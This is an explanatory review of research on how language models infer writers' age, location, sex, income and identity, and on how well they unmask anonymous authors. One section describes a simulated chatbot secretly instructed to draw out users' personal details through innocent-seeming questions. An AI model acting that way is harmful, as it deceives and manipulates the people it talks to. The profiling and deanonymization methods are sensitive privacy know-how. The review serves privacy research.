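# What language models infer about the people who write text

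## Text as evidence about its writer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from enormous collections of human writing. What people write depends partly on who they are. A retired nurse in Leeds and a student in Texas choose different words, mention different shops and make different spelling mistakes. A text is therefore evidence about its writer, and a model that has processed billions of texts is well placed to use that evidence.

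Privacy researchers want to know how much a stranger could learn about someone by giving that person's posts to a language model. Researchers who study how the models work internally want to know whether a model forms something like a guess about the writer during ordinary prediction, and whether that guess affects what it writes next.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. This is called next-token prediction. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

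A model acquires this ability during pretraining. Developers run billions of tokens of text through it and have it predict each one. When a prediction is wrong, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the right token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. It turns a model that predicts web pages into an assistant that answers questions.

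Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular text into a prediction. Because the weights of a finished model don't change between prompts, anything the model infers about a writer during a conversation is in the activations. It is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product around the model stores notes and later feeds them back in as text.

Nothing in pretraining rewards a correct guess about the writer as such. Only the next token counts.

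### Attributes, identity and stance

An author attribute is a property of the writer, such as age, location, sex, income, occupation or expertise. Attribute inference means estimating an attribute that the text does not state. If someone writes "I'm 34", their age needs no inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to conclusions that chatbots draw about them, separates extracting the facts a person has stated from deriving further attributes from those facts. If a woman mentions that her daughter starts sixth form in September, the daughter and the school are stated facts. A reader can infer that the mother probably lives in Britain and is probably over 35. Privacy research has sometimes counted both steps as inference, so a high score in that research is less impressive if the text stated many of the answers.

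Authorship attribution means naming the individual who wrote a text, and its difficulty depends a great deal on how the researcher sets the task. *Unravelling Interlanguage Facts via Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), a paper on guessing a writer's native language, lists several versions. A system may have to pick the author from a list that is sure to contain the right name, decide whether a particular suspect wrote a text, or decide whether two texts have the same author without naming anybody. A blind guess succeeds one time in five when the list has five names, but almost never when every user of a large website is a candidate.

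Deciding whether two texts share an author is useful for deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real identity or to another account. The older methods for such tasks come from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. A combination of attributes can also identify a writer. For example, there are many vets, and many people in any given county, but a village of 900 may have only one vet.

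Stance is the position expressed in a text for or against a stated target, such as a policy or a candidate. Unlike age, it is a property of the text rather than the writer. A speechwriter, or a student assigned a side in a debate, can write a passage with a clear stance and privately hold the opposite view. Stance is also narrower than ideology, which is a person's or party's position on a general political dimension such as left to right. Someone who opposes one tax may be anywhere on that dimension.

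### How a guess about the writer can improve prediction

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A small example, with invented numbers, shows how it relates to predicting words.

Suppose that one writer in ten is British, so that before reading anything the probability that a writer is British (the "prior") is 0.1. British writers use the word "queue" in 2% of their texts, and everyone else uses it in 0.2%. Now take 10,000 texts. British writers produced 1,000 of them, and 20 of those contain "queue". Other writers produced 9,000, and 18 of those contain it. Of the 38 texts with the word, 20 are British, or about 53%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

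P(British | "queue") = (0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.002 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The word is rare even among the British. It is good evidence because they use it ten times as often as other people do.

Suppose next that the task is to predict how the writer will spell "colour". British writers spell it that way 95% of the time, and others do so 5% of the time. Without evidence about the writer, the chance of "colour" is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. After "queue" it is 0.526 × 0.95 + 0.474 × 0.05, or about 0.52. (This assumes that once the writer's nationality is known, "queue" has no further bearing on the spelling.) Seeing "queue" nearly quadruples the chance of "colour", only because it makes the writer more likely to be British.

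Training rewards this sort of improvement. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Across texts that contain "queue", a predictor that stays at 0.14 has an average penalty of about 1.10 each time the word comes up, and a predictor that has moved to 0.52 has an average penalty of about 0.69. Training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty.

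Nationality in this example is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain or predict what is observed. If z stands for the type of writer, the general form of the calculation is:

P(next token | text) = sum over all z of P(next token | text, z) × P(z | text)

One way to predict the next token is to estimate how probable each type of writer is, given the text so far, and average the predictions for each type using those probabilities as weights. Theorists have used the same structure for other hidden quantities. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as generated by first drawing a hidden context and then drawing words that depend on it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model has to infer a hidden concept that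 runs through a whole document to predict coherent next tokens. The hidden quantity could be the topic or genre, but it could also be the writer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do represent properties of the person likely to have produced a text.

A predictor could reach 0.52 without any guess about nationality, by recording how often "colour" turns up in texts that contain "queue", so the arithmetic does not establish that language models infer a writer's nationality. With a single cue, the two methods make identical predictions. Direct counting becomes harder as cues accumulate, however. Twenty cues that are each present or absent can combine in more than a million ways, most of which will never occur in the training text. If the cues are independent of one another within each group of writers, a predictor that infers nationality needs only 43 numbers: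 the prior, the frequency of each cue in the two groups, and the frequency of "colour" in the same two groups. This is a reason to expect a trained network to contain something like a variable for the writer, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### Elicited and implicit inference

An elicited inference is a guess about the writer that a model gives when asked. For example, a user might paste in a forum post, ask where its author lives, and receive the name of a city. An implicit inference is information about the writer that affects a model's output without being asked for. The model might continue the same post in British spelling, or simplify an explanation because the question seemed to come from a beginner.

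A model's correct answer to "who wrote this?" does not show that the model uses that information in ordinary prediction. The question is part of the text the model processes, and it may trigger a computation that would not otherwise have happened. Similarly, someone can read a letter for its news without thinking about the sender's age, and still make a decent estimate of it when a friend asks. A model may also decline to guess who wrote a text, or guess badly, and still match the writer's spelling.

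Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, make a similar distinction in the study of grammar. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Alternatively, the researcher can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions, and Hu and Levy point out that the report is not guaranteed to match what the model represents internally.

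The direct method is fairly easy to apply to writers. Researchers take two versions of a passage that differ in a single cue, such as "queue" in one and "line" in the other, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to what follows, without asking it about the author. This works best when researchers can see the probabilities. Companies that offer a model only through a closed interface often withhold them, so researchers must generate many continuations and count the results instead.

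The literature also uses "explicit" and "implicit" in another sense, to describe where the evidence comes from. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), which concerns what chatbots conclude about the people they talk to, contrasts explicit cues that a researcher has planted in a prompt with beliefs that a model forms from natural conversation. Either kind of evidence can lead to an implicit inference in the earlier sense, as long as nobody asks the model for its guess.

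### Probes and steering

If changing a cue in the text changes the model's prediction, the cue mattered, but the model may have guessed something about the writer or only associated some words with others. To find out more, researchers look at the model's activations.

A probe is a simple classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for age, they collect texts by writers whose ages they know, run each text through the model and save the activations from one of its layers (the successive stages of its computation). They then fit the classifier to part of the collection, often just by finding a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for older writers and low for younger ones. Finally, they test it on texts they didn't use for fitting. If it does much better than chance, the activations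 contain information that correlates with age.

Even if a probe can predict a writer's age from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of models, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also be detecting something other than age. If the older writers in the collection tend to write about pensions, a probe that detects that topic will score well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a successful probe as evidence that the activations correlate with the property, which seems right. It takes the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is missing.

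In steering, researchers change a model's activations while it processes a text, without changing its weights, and observe how its output changes. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common method, in which researchers average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that points from one group towards the other. Researchers add some multiple of this vector to the activations, and the remaining layers process the result.

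In the spelling example, the two groups would be texts by British writers and texts by everyone else. If adding the vector raises the probability of "colour" in a passage with no British cues, then something along that direction influences spelling. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts such interventions among the most direct tests of whether a feature has a causal effect on output or merely accompanies it. But if the British texts were mostly about football, the vector represents football as well as nationality. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and the result is then weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

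### Precision and recall

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure when the thing sought is rare. In the invented population above, a program that labels every writer "not British" is right 90% of the time but never finds a British one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give a more extreme example in which only 100 of a million tweets are about one company's pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100 tweets.

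Precision is the share of a system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the targets that it correctly identifies. For example, a system might try to identify the owners of 200 anonymous accounts, all of whom can be found. If it names only 50 owners and gets 45 right, its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%.

A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when the evidence is strong, but this lowers its recall, so either figure means little without the other. Some researchers combine them in a score called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 is 0.36, much closer to the lower figure than the higher. The separate figures are more informative for the account owners. High precision with low recall means that the system does not identify most of them, but any name it gives is probably correct.

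## Guessing age, place, sex, income and expertise

Most recent work on attribute inference follows an experiment that Staab, Vero and colleagues described in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and explicitly asked for each user's age, sex, income and other attributes. The models are now about three years old, but later researchers have reused the prompt and the list of attributes, and have had to deal with a weakness in the experiment's method for deciding which answers were right.

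### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues took 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site made up of many separate forums, or subreddits, where most people write under invented names. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, an average of 11 per person. Members of the team read them and looked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They wrote down each attribute they could work out and rated, from 1 to 5, how certain they were and how hard it had been. This took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels, of which they used the 1,066 rated at least 3 for certainty.

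The nine models tested received the comments and their dates but not the subreddit names. The prompt instructed each model to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step about each attribute and give three guesses in order. It listed five income bands and six education levels. A guess of an exact age counted as correct if it was within five years of the label.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and the right answer was among its three guesses 95.2% of the time. It got 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age. Its lowest score, 62.5% for income, is based on only 40 labels. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%. Staab and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised the comments, by giving them the first part of each of 720 longer comments and asking for the rest. Apart from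 a few web addresses, jokes and other stock text, the models could not reproduce them.

In one example from the paper, a comment about driving to work, the writer complains of a "nasty intersection" and says "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right first pulls over to the left and waits for the traffic to clear. GPT-4 guessed Melbourne, and GPT-4's explanation was that drivers use the manoeuvre particularly there. The phrase is much stronger evidence than "queue" in the earlier example, because few people outside a handful of places have reason to write it. The writer also mentions "my commute", so they are probably a resident and not a tourist.

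Other examples depend on arithmetic or dialect. A writer who remembers being six during the 1969 moon landing was born in about 1963. A comment full of Singaporean slang probably comes from Singapore. To protect the real users, Staab and colleagues made up all the examples they printed but kept them close to the originals. They illustrate the kinds of clues a model can use, but they are not evidence of how often it succeeds.

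### A chatbot that asks the questions

A chatbot can ask about someone's commute instead of waiting for them to mention a hook turn. Staab and colleagues simulated this because a trial on real people would have raised ethical problems. They gave GPT-4 the public role of a friendly conversation partner and a hidden instruction to find out the user's location, age and sex. At each turn, it wrote a private summary of what it had learned, then told an invented story about itself and asked an innocent-looking question, such as one about the local traffic or the user's favourite beer.

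A second copy of GPT-4 played the user, with an invented profile and instructions not to reveal the user's location, age or sex. Over 224 conversations with 20 such users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

The result for sex is modest, since a coin toss would be right about half the time. The result for location is more impressive because the answer could be any city. But GPT-4 both wrote the clues and interpreted them. If it associates a certain kind of childhood memory with Athens, it will mention that memory when playing an Athenian and recognise it when playing the investigator. Real people may give different clues and may be much less guarded than a simulated user told to keep quiet, so the success rate with them could be higher or lower.

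### Agreement with a human reader

The researchers inferred the 520 Reddit users' ages, incomes and other labels from their comments rather than asking them. The 85.5% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. If both the reader and GPT-4 mistake a woman's comments for a man's, GPT-4's guess is still scored as correct.

Staab and colleagues had a second reader label about a quarter of the dataset, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly sure of. This is good evidence that the readers were consistent, but they may have agreed on some labels because they shared a wrong assumption. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222 labels. On Twitter accounts with a recorded sex for each owner, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, compared with 97.8% against the readers' labels.

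The choice of material also raised the score. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 subreddits that they thought likely to reveal attributes, including forums for particular cities and forums aimed at women or at men. They also labelled an attribute only when a reader found an answer. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and they scored the models on about a quarter of these. A sensible person would have declined to guess the rest, and we don't know how often GPT-4 would have guessed them correctly.

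In many of the scored cases, the text more or less stated the answer. The readers rated 311 of the 1,184 original labels at the easiest level, which Staab and colleagues illustrate with a comment whose writer mentions having "a Masters degree in my pocket". For occupation, 45 of 79 labels were at this level. Only 89 labels overall were at the two hardest levels.

The readers could see where each comment had appeared, but the models could not. 51 of the labels depended on this information, as when someone posted in the forum for Houston. GPT-4 still inferred many of these labels from the text alone.

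### Invented people with known attributes

Researchers who invent the writers know every attribute in advance. For *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 300 profiles with the same eight attributes. Language models then wrote comments as these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, with instructions to stay in character without stating the attributes. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments. Forty volunteers who tried to tell its comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

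GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, about ten points below its original 85.5% on real Reddit users. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the difference to real people sometimes stating their age, location or income, which SynthPAI's simulated users avoided. If they are right, GPT-4 got part of its Reddit score by extracting stated facts.

Although the people in this test were invented, human readers still affected which cases it included. The team labeled the comments by hand with what a reader could infer, and these labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. The team then discarded the labels that didn't match, leaving 1,110. The test therefore omits roughly one case in six, the ones where the text misled a person and would probably mislead a model too.

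The invented people may also be too typical. GPT-4 described how someone with each profile would probably write, and the simulated users followed those descriptions. If GPT-4 associates plumbers with blunt writing, the plumbers in SynthPAI will write bluntly, and a model with the same association will easily guess their occupation.

### Newer models, education and occupation

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on SynthPAI with the prompt from the 2023 experiment. They also tested their own more elaborate system, AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four copies of a model. One plans, one fetches posts ten at a time, one infers attributes from each batch, and one removes contradictions from the growing profile. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

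| Attribute | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, Reddit | Yukhymenko and colleagues: GPT-4, SynthPAI | Du and colleagues: GPT-5, SynthPAI, single prompt | Du and colleagues: GPT-5, SynthPAI, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
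| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

With the same prompt, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by between 0.4 and 4.5 points on each attribute. This is a small gain for more than two years of development, and some of it may come from GPT-5 having been trained on SynthPAI, which had been public for about a year. Splitting up the work helped much more, raising the score for occupation by 19 points and for age by 13, so the comments contained information that GPT-5 missed when given them all at once.

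The eight attributes do not include expertise itself. Education and occupation are the closest, but a person can know a lot about engines without a degree or a job in a garage. The clues to education can be indirect. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a teacher mentions that colleagues with a higher degree now earn more under a fixed salary table, so a reader can conclude that the teacher has only a bachelor's degree.

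To test AutoProfiler on real people, Du and colleagues used tweets by academic researchers and computer science PhD students, after software had masked names, places and organisations. They checked its conclusions by hand against the researchers' homepages and professional profiles. Because these records come from outside the text, they are a better check than a reader's impression. With GPT-5, 90% of the attributes AutoProfiler inferred for researchers were correct, as were 91% of those it inferred for PhD students. However, these figures measure precision, because they cover only the attributes that AutoProfiler reported. Academics also tend to tweet about their work, so they may be unusually easy to profile.

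### Labels that users gave themselves

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used a collection of real Reddit users who had put their age or sex in their "flair", a short tag beside a username. They selected 208 users whose tags were consistent over time and removed comments that directly stated the writer's age or sex. That left 93,591 comments, an average of about 450 per person, which is 40 times the average in the 2023 experiment. They included labels even if a human reader could not have guessed them.

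GraphProfiler uses a model to extract items such as people, places and habits from each post and link them in a graph, where each item keeps a reference to the post it came from. To guess an attribute, the model searches the graph for relevant items and cites the ones it used. It guessed age correctly for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. The single prompt from 2023 was more accurate, at 92.1% over both attributes, although seven users had histories too long for the model to read at once.

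Models can match self-reported labels well, at least for age and sex and when they have hundreds of comments to work from. Khan and colleagues scored age somewhat generously, counting a guessed range as right if it contained the labelled age. Their 2026 study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On SynthPAI, GraphProfiler scored 86.7% and GPT-4 scored 76%, but the two scores aren't comparable, because Khan and colleagues used only 700 of the labels and accepted a correct country where the label named a city.

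GraphProfiler cited 2.6% of a user's posts as evidence for a typical guess about age, and 3.1% for sex. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only the cited posts, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts chosen at random. They also deleted the cited posts for 30 users whose attributes GraphProfiler had guessed correctly, and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, so most of these users had left enough clues in their other posts. In one SynthPAI case, GraphProfiler inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life. Without those posts, it guessed a medium income.

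### A seventeen-year-old who writes formally

A model can guess correctly about most people by knowing what is typical of their group. Staab and colleagues tested this knowledge without using any writing. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about a person from US census records, such as occupation and area, and asked it for another. GPT-4 clearly did better than always giving the most common answer, and for place of birth, income and sex it almost matched a program trained on about 100,000 of the records.

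This kind of knowledge is useful on average but misleading about unusual people. For a typical writer, applying a stereotype and noticing details about the individual lead to the same answer, so a test full of typical writers can't show which a model is doing. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used writers who don't fit the stereotypes. Three community college students had answered the extra-credit question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. A 17-year-old male wrote 56 words of careful, formal prose about the "numerous interpretations" of happiness. A 28-year-old woman mentioned her home, her car and a full stomach. A 45-year-old man wanted ice hockey season tickets.

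Lee showed six models the three answers, along with the writers' ages and sexes, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. Random matching is right a third of the time. In a separate test, she withheld the ages and asked the models to estimate them. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as right if it was within three years or if a stated range included 17.

| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly |
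|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 33 of 36 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 12 of 17 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 20 of 40 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 4 of 42 | 0% |

The three weakest models usually gave the 28-year-old woman the answer meant for the teenager. When Lee told DeepSeek V4 the truth and asked it to explain its answer, 68 of its 114 replies contained some form of the word "stereotype". In some of these, it wrote that it had treated an interest in sport and a grammar mistake as signs of adolescence.

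Guessing that an adult wrote the formal answer is reasonable if most prose of that kind comes from adults, and one unusual teenager doesn't change that. The stated confidence of 88% is harder to defend, because 56 words about happiness aren't enough evidence to be that sure of anyone's age.

The success of Claude Fable 5 is also hard to interpret. It matched the teenager's answer to his age in 33 of 36 attempts, but without the list of ages, its guesses were close to 17 only about a quarter of the time. It may have succeeded without recognising a 17-year-old from his writing, either by comparing the three answers and ruling out the alternatives or by treating the task as a puzzle in which the obvious solution was probably wrong.

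The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. A sentence reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. Mentioning that the answers came from a community-college biology final lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 94% to 69%.

Lee presents the work as a case study, and it has severe limits. More than a thousand sessions used the same three texts, so the results provide a lot of evidence about these answers but very little about teenagers in general. Lee did not give the task to people, who might do no better. The signed originals are lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages.

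### Confidence

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence didn't help in deciding which of its answers to trust. Across all the matching tests, it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Its average confidence in Lee's blind test was still close to its accuracy (64% and 63%), as it would be for a well-calibrated forecaster. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the tendency was weak.

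Du and colleagues got a much more favourable result. They took 1,000 attributes that AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, had inferred about real Reddit users, and two of the researchers judged whether each was correct. Every attribute with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 was judged correct. These made up 98% of the total, which left too few attributes with lower confidence to establish much about them. However, the judges had no outside record of who the users were, so they could catch conclusions that the comments did not support, but not reasonable conclusions that happened to be false, which is the sort of error Lee's teenager produces.

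### Errors by group

A high overall score can hide poor accuracy on smaller groups. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) includes a test in which models guessed the attributes of survey panel members from their posts. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, but 79% of the panel was White, so always answering "White" would have been equally accurate. Claude identified 96% of the White panel members but did little better than chance on every other group.

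Accuracy can also vary with a person's politics. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) compared guesses about the owners of X accounts with the owners' survey answers. GPT-4o was significantly worse at identifying the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. The study found no significant bias by sex or politics in guesses about age, sex or socioeconomic status.

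Refusals complicate all these comparisons, because a model can raise its precision by skipping hard cases. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers in 15 sessions, 12 of them after the prompt mentioned the community college. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured the effect of missing answers in a related task, guessing race from the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled only half of them. An older tool was more accurate than Haiku when limited to the half it was most confident about. The voters Haiku skipped also differed in age from those it labelled, which inflated the estimated age gap by six years.

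## Naming the author and linking anonymous accounts

Even a correct list of attributes can fit hundreds of people. A language model can identify a text's author in two ways. It may recognise the author because its training data contained a lot of their writing, as a regular reader might recognise an unsigned column by a favourite journalist. Someone can also give it a source to compare the text with, such as a set of candidate accounts or the web, and ask it to look for a person who fits.

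A model can recognize an author from the text alone, but only if it has already learned from that person's writing. It can also identify people it has never encountered by matching the text to another account or a public profile, if it can find one.

### Recognising the author of a single text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested recognition on 18,677 texts by giving a model one text at a time and asking who wrote it. The model had no web access, no list of candidate authors and no writing samples to compare. It replied with a name (or a username for posts on Reddit), its evidence and a confidence level.

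Most of the texts were 15,136 peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in which 3,342 people anonymously assessed other researchers' papers. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Hal Daumé III, who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part of the study himself so that his co-authors never saw the reviews.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55.4% of them. This figure allows for abbreviated first names and missing or added middle names. With exact matching it is 50.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. Picking names at random from a list of all 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

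Reddit is a harder test, because most users are not public figures. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of 1,258 recent comments, and it identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. Its accuracy was 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Accuracy was also higher for people who had posted more in the forum over the previous year. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 2% of comments by people with no earlier activity there, 13% for those with up to 50 posts and comments, and 69% for those with more than 500.

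Longer texts were easier to attribute. Among short stories and extracts from novels, Fable 5.2 named the author for 4 of the 29 texts under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words.

### Ruling out memorised answers

A model could do well on this test without recognising anybody if its training data included the same text with the author's name, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination can't explain the ICML result, since the reviewers' names were never public. Desai and colleagues also used 398 reviews, nearly all unpublished, that six researchers contributed from their own files. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 56% of them.

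The remaining texts were public: Reddit comments, fiction, reviews published by journals, and research papers on language processing. The team used only texts that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so the model can't have trained on them. It still named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments and at least one author of 43% of the papers, excluding papers that an AI-text detector flagged as machine-written.

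The guarantee is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the team finished collecting data. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but Desai and colleagues point out that such dates generally describe pretraining, not later stages of training. Opus 5.5's 17% on Reddit is therefore more reliable than Fable 5.2's 31%.

A model can also learn an author's name from the software around it. In an early run, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when it named the author of a text the account holder had written. The team avoided this by sending nearly all its queries through APIs, which do not pass on personal account details.

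### Topic, citations and style

A model can name an author without recognising their style. Citations can identify a reviewer, for example, because reviewers often tell authors to cite the reviewer's own papers. Of the 1,559 public journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. The 17% figure would be higher without machine-written reviews. The detector flagged about half of the public reviews as AI-generated, and for those, models could name the person who submitted the review only 1–4% of the time.

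A model might identify a research paper's author because it knows who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords on a paper's topic and asked it to name two researchers who worked on that problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when Opus 5.5 had the title and abstract. It was right for 76% of the papers when it had the full text and was asked the usual question about who wrote it.

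Desai and colleagues conclude that topic alone is not enough, and the low score for keywords supports them. But a title and abstract contain little personal style, and they were enough for about half of the papers. The full text adds more prose, but also technical detail and sometimes citations of the authors' earlier work. Much of the success with papers therefore probably comes from knowing who works on what in a research field.

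The models' explanations usually cite both content and style. Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* with 27% confidence, citing the reviewer's remark "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing. It was 93% confident that Joyce Carol Oates had written a new story in *The New Yorker*, citing her clipped sentences without subjects and her style of menacing dialogue.

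These explanations may not describe how the model arrived at the name. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon use web searches to check 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations of ICML reviews, and it rated 95.9% of them as supported. If that is right, the models mostly didn't invent facts about the reviewers, but a model can produce a name in some other way and then give true facts about that person as its reasons.

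### Confidence and familiarity

In Lee's test with the three students, most models' stated confidence was useless for deciding which answers to trust. Fable 5.2's confidence in naming authors was much more informative. On the public texts, it was right 27% of the time but its confidence averaged 17%, so it tended to be underconfident. It was at least 25% confident in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

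For every 100 texts, Fable 5.2 names the author fairly confidently for about 25, and 22 of those names are right. It gets about 27 right altogether, so someone who ignored its less confident answers would lose about five correct names and avoid nearly all the wrong ones. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The figure was 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was the least accurate model on the ICML reviews and had the highest average confidence. The 87% applies to this mix of texts and would probably be lower in a collection with fewer well-known writers.

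A model's rating of its own familiarity with a person is the best predictor of whether it will recognise them. Desai and colleagues gave models only a name or username and asked for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 never named a reviewer it had rated 0, but it correctly identified the reviewer for about 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by writers who were unfamiliar to it.

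On Reddit, the familiarity rating was a better predictor of whether Opus 5.5 identified an account than a count of the person's recent posts. Between an identified account and an unidentified one, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher post count about 78% of the time. A count of last year's posts in one forum would miss heavy posting from years ago, or in other forums that the developers included in the training data.

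The same pattern appears when the author is an AI model. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts written by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts written by 24 models released in 2026. It nearly always recognised the developer when it was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

More reasoning helps a model identify people who are only slightly familiar to it. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can adjust how much they write. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest improved Fable 5.2's accuracy by 36 percentage points for Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, although there were only 19 of these. It made almost no difference for very familiar accounts, which Fable 5.2 identified about 90% of the time at every setting.

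A model that can recognise a writer can often imitate them too. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. In a separate query, they asked it who had written each one. It attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition. Because Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations, this doesn't establish that they would fool the writer's friends.

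Language models are quickly getting better at identifying who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Adewumi and colleagues and by Hicke and Mimno, which found that language models could identify famous authors but struggled with less popular ones. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit commenters as Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. Having another model rewrite a text lowers the risk that its author will be identified, but doesn't eliminate it.

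### Kelsey Piper's test and attempts to repeat it

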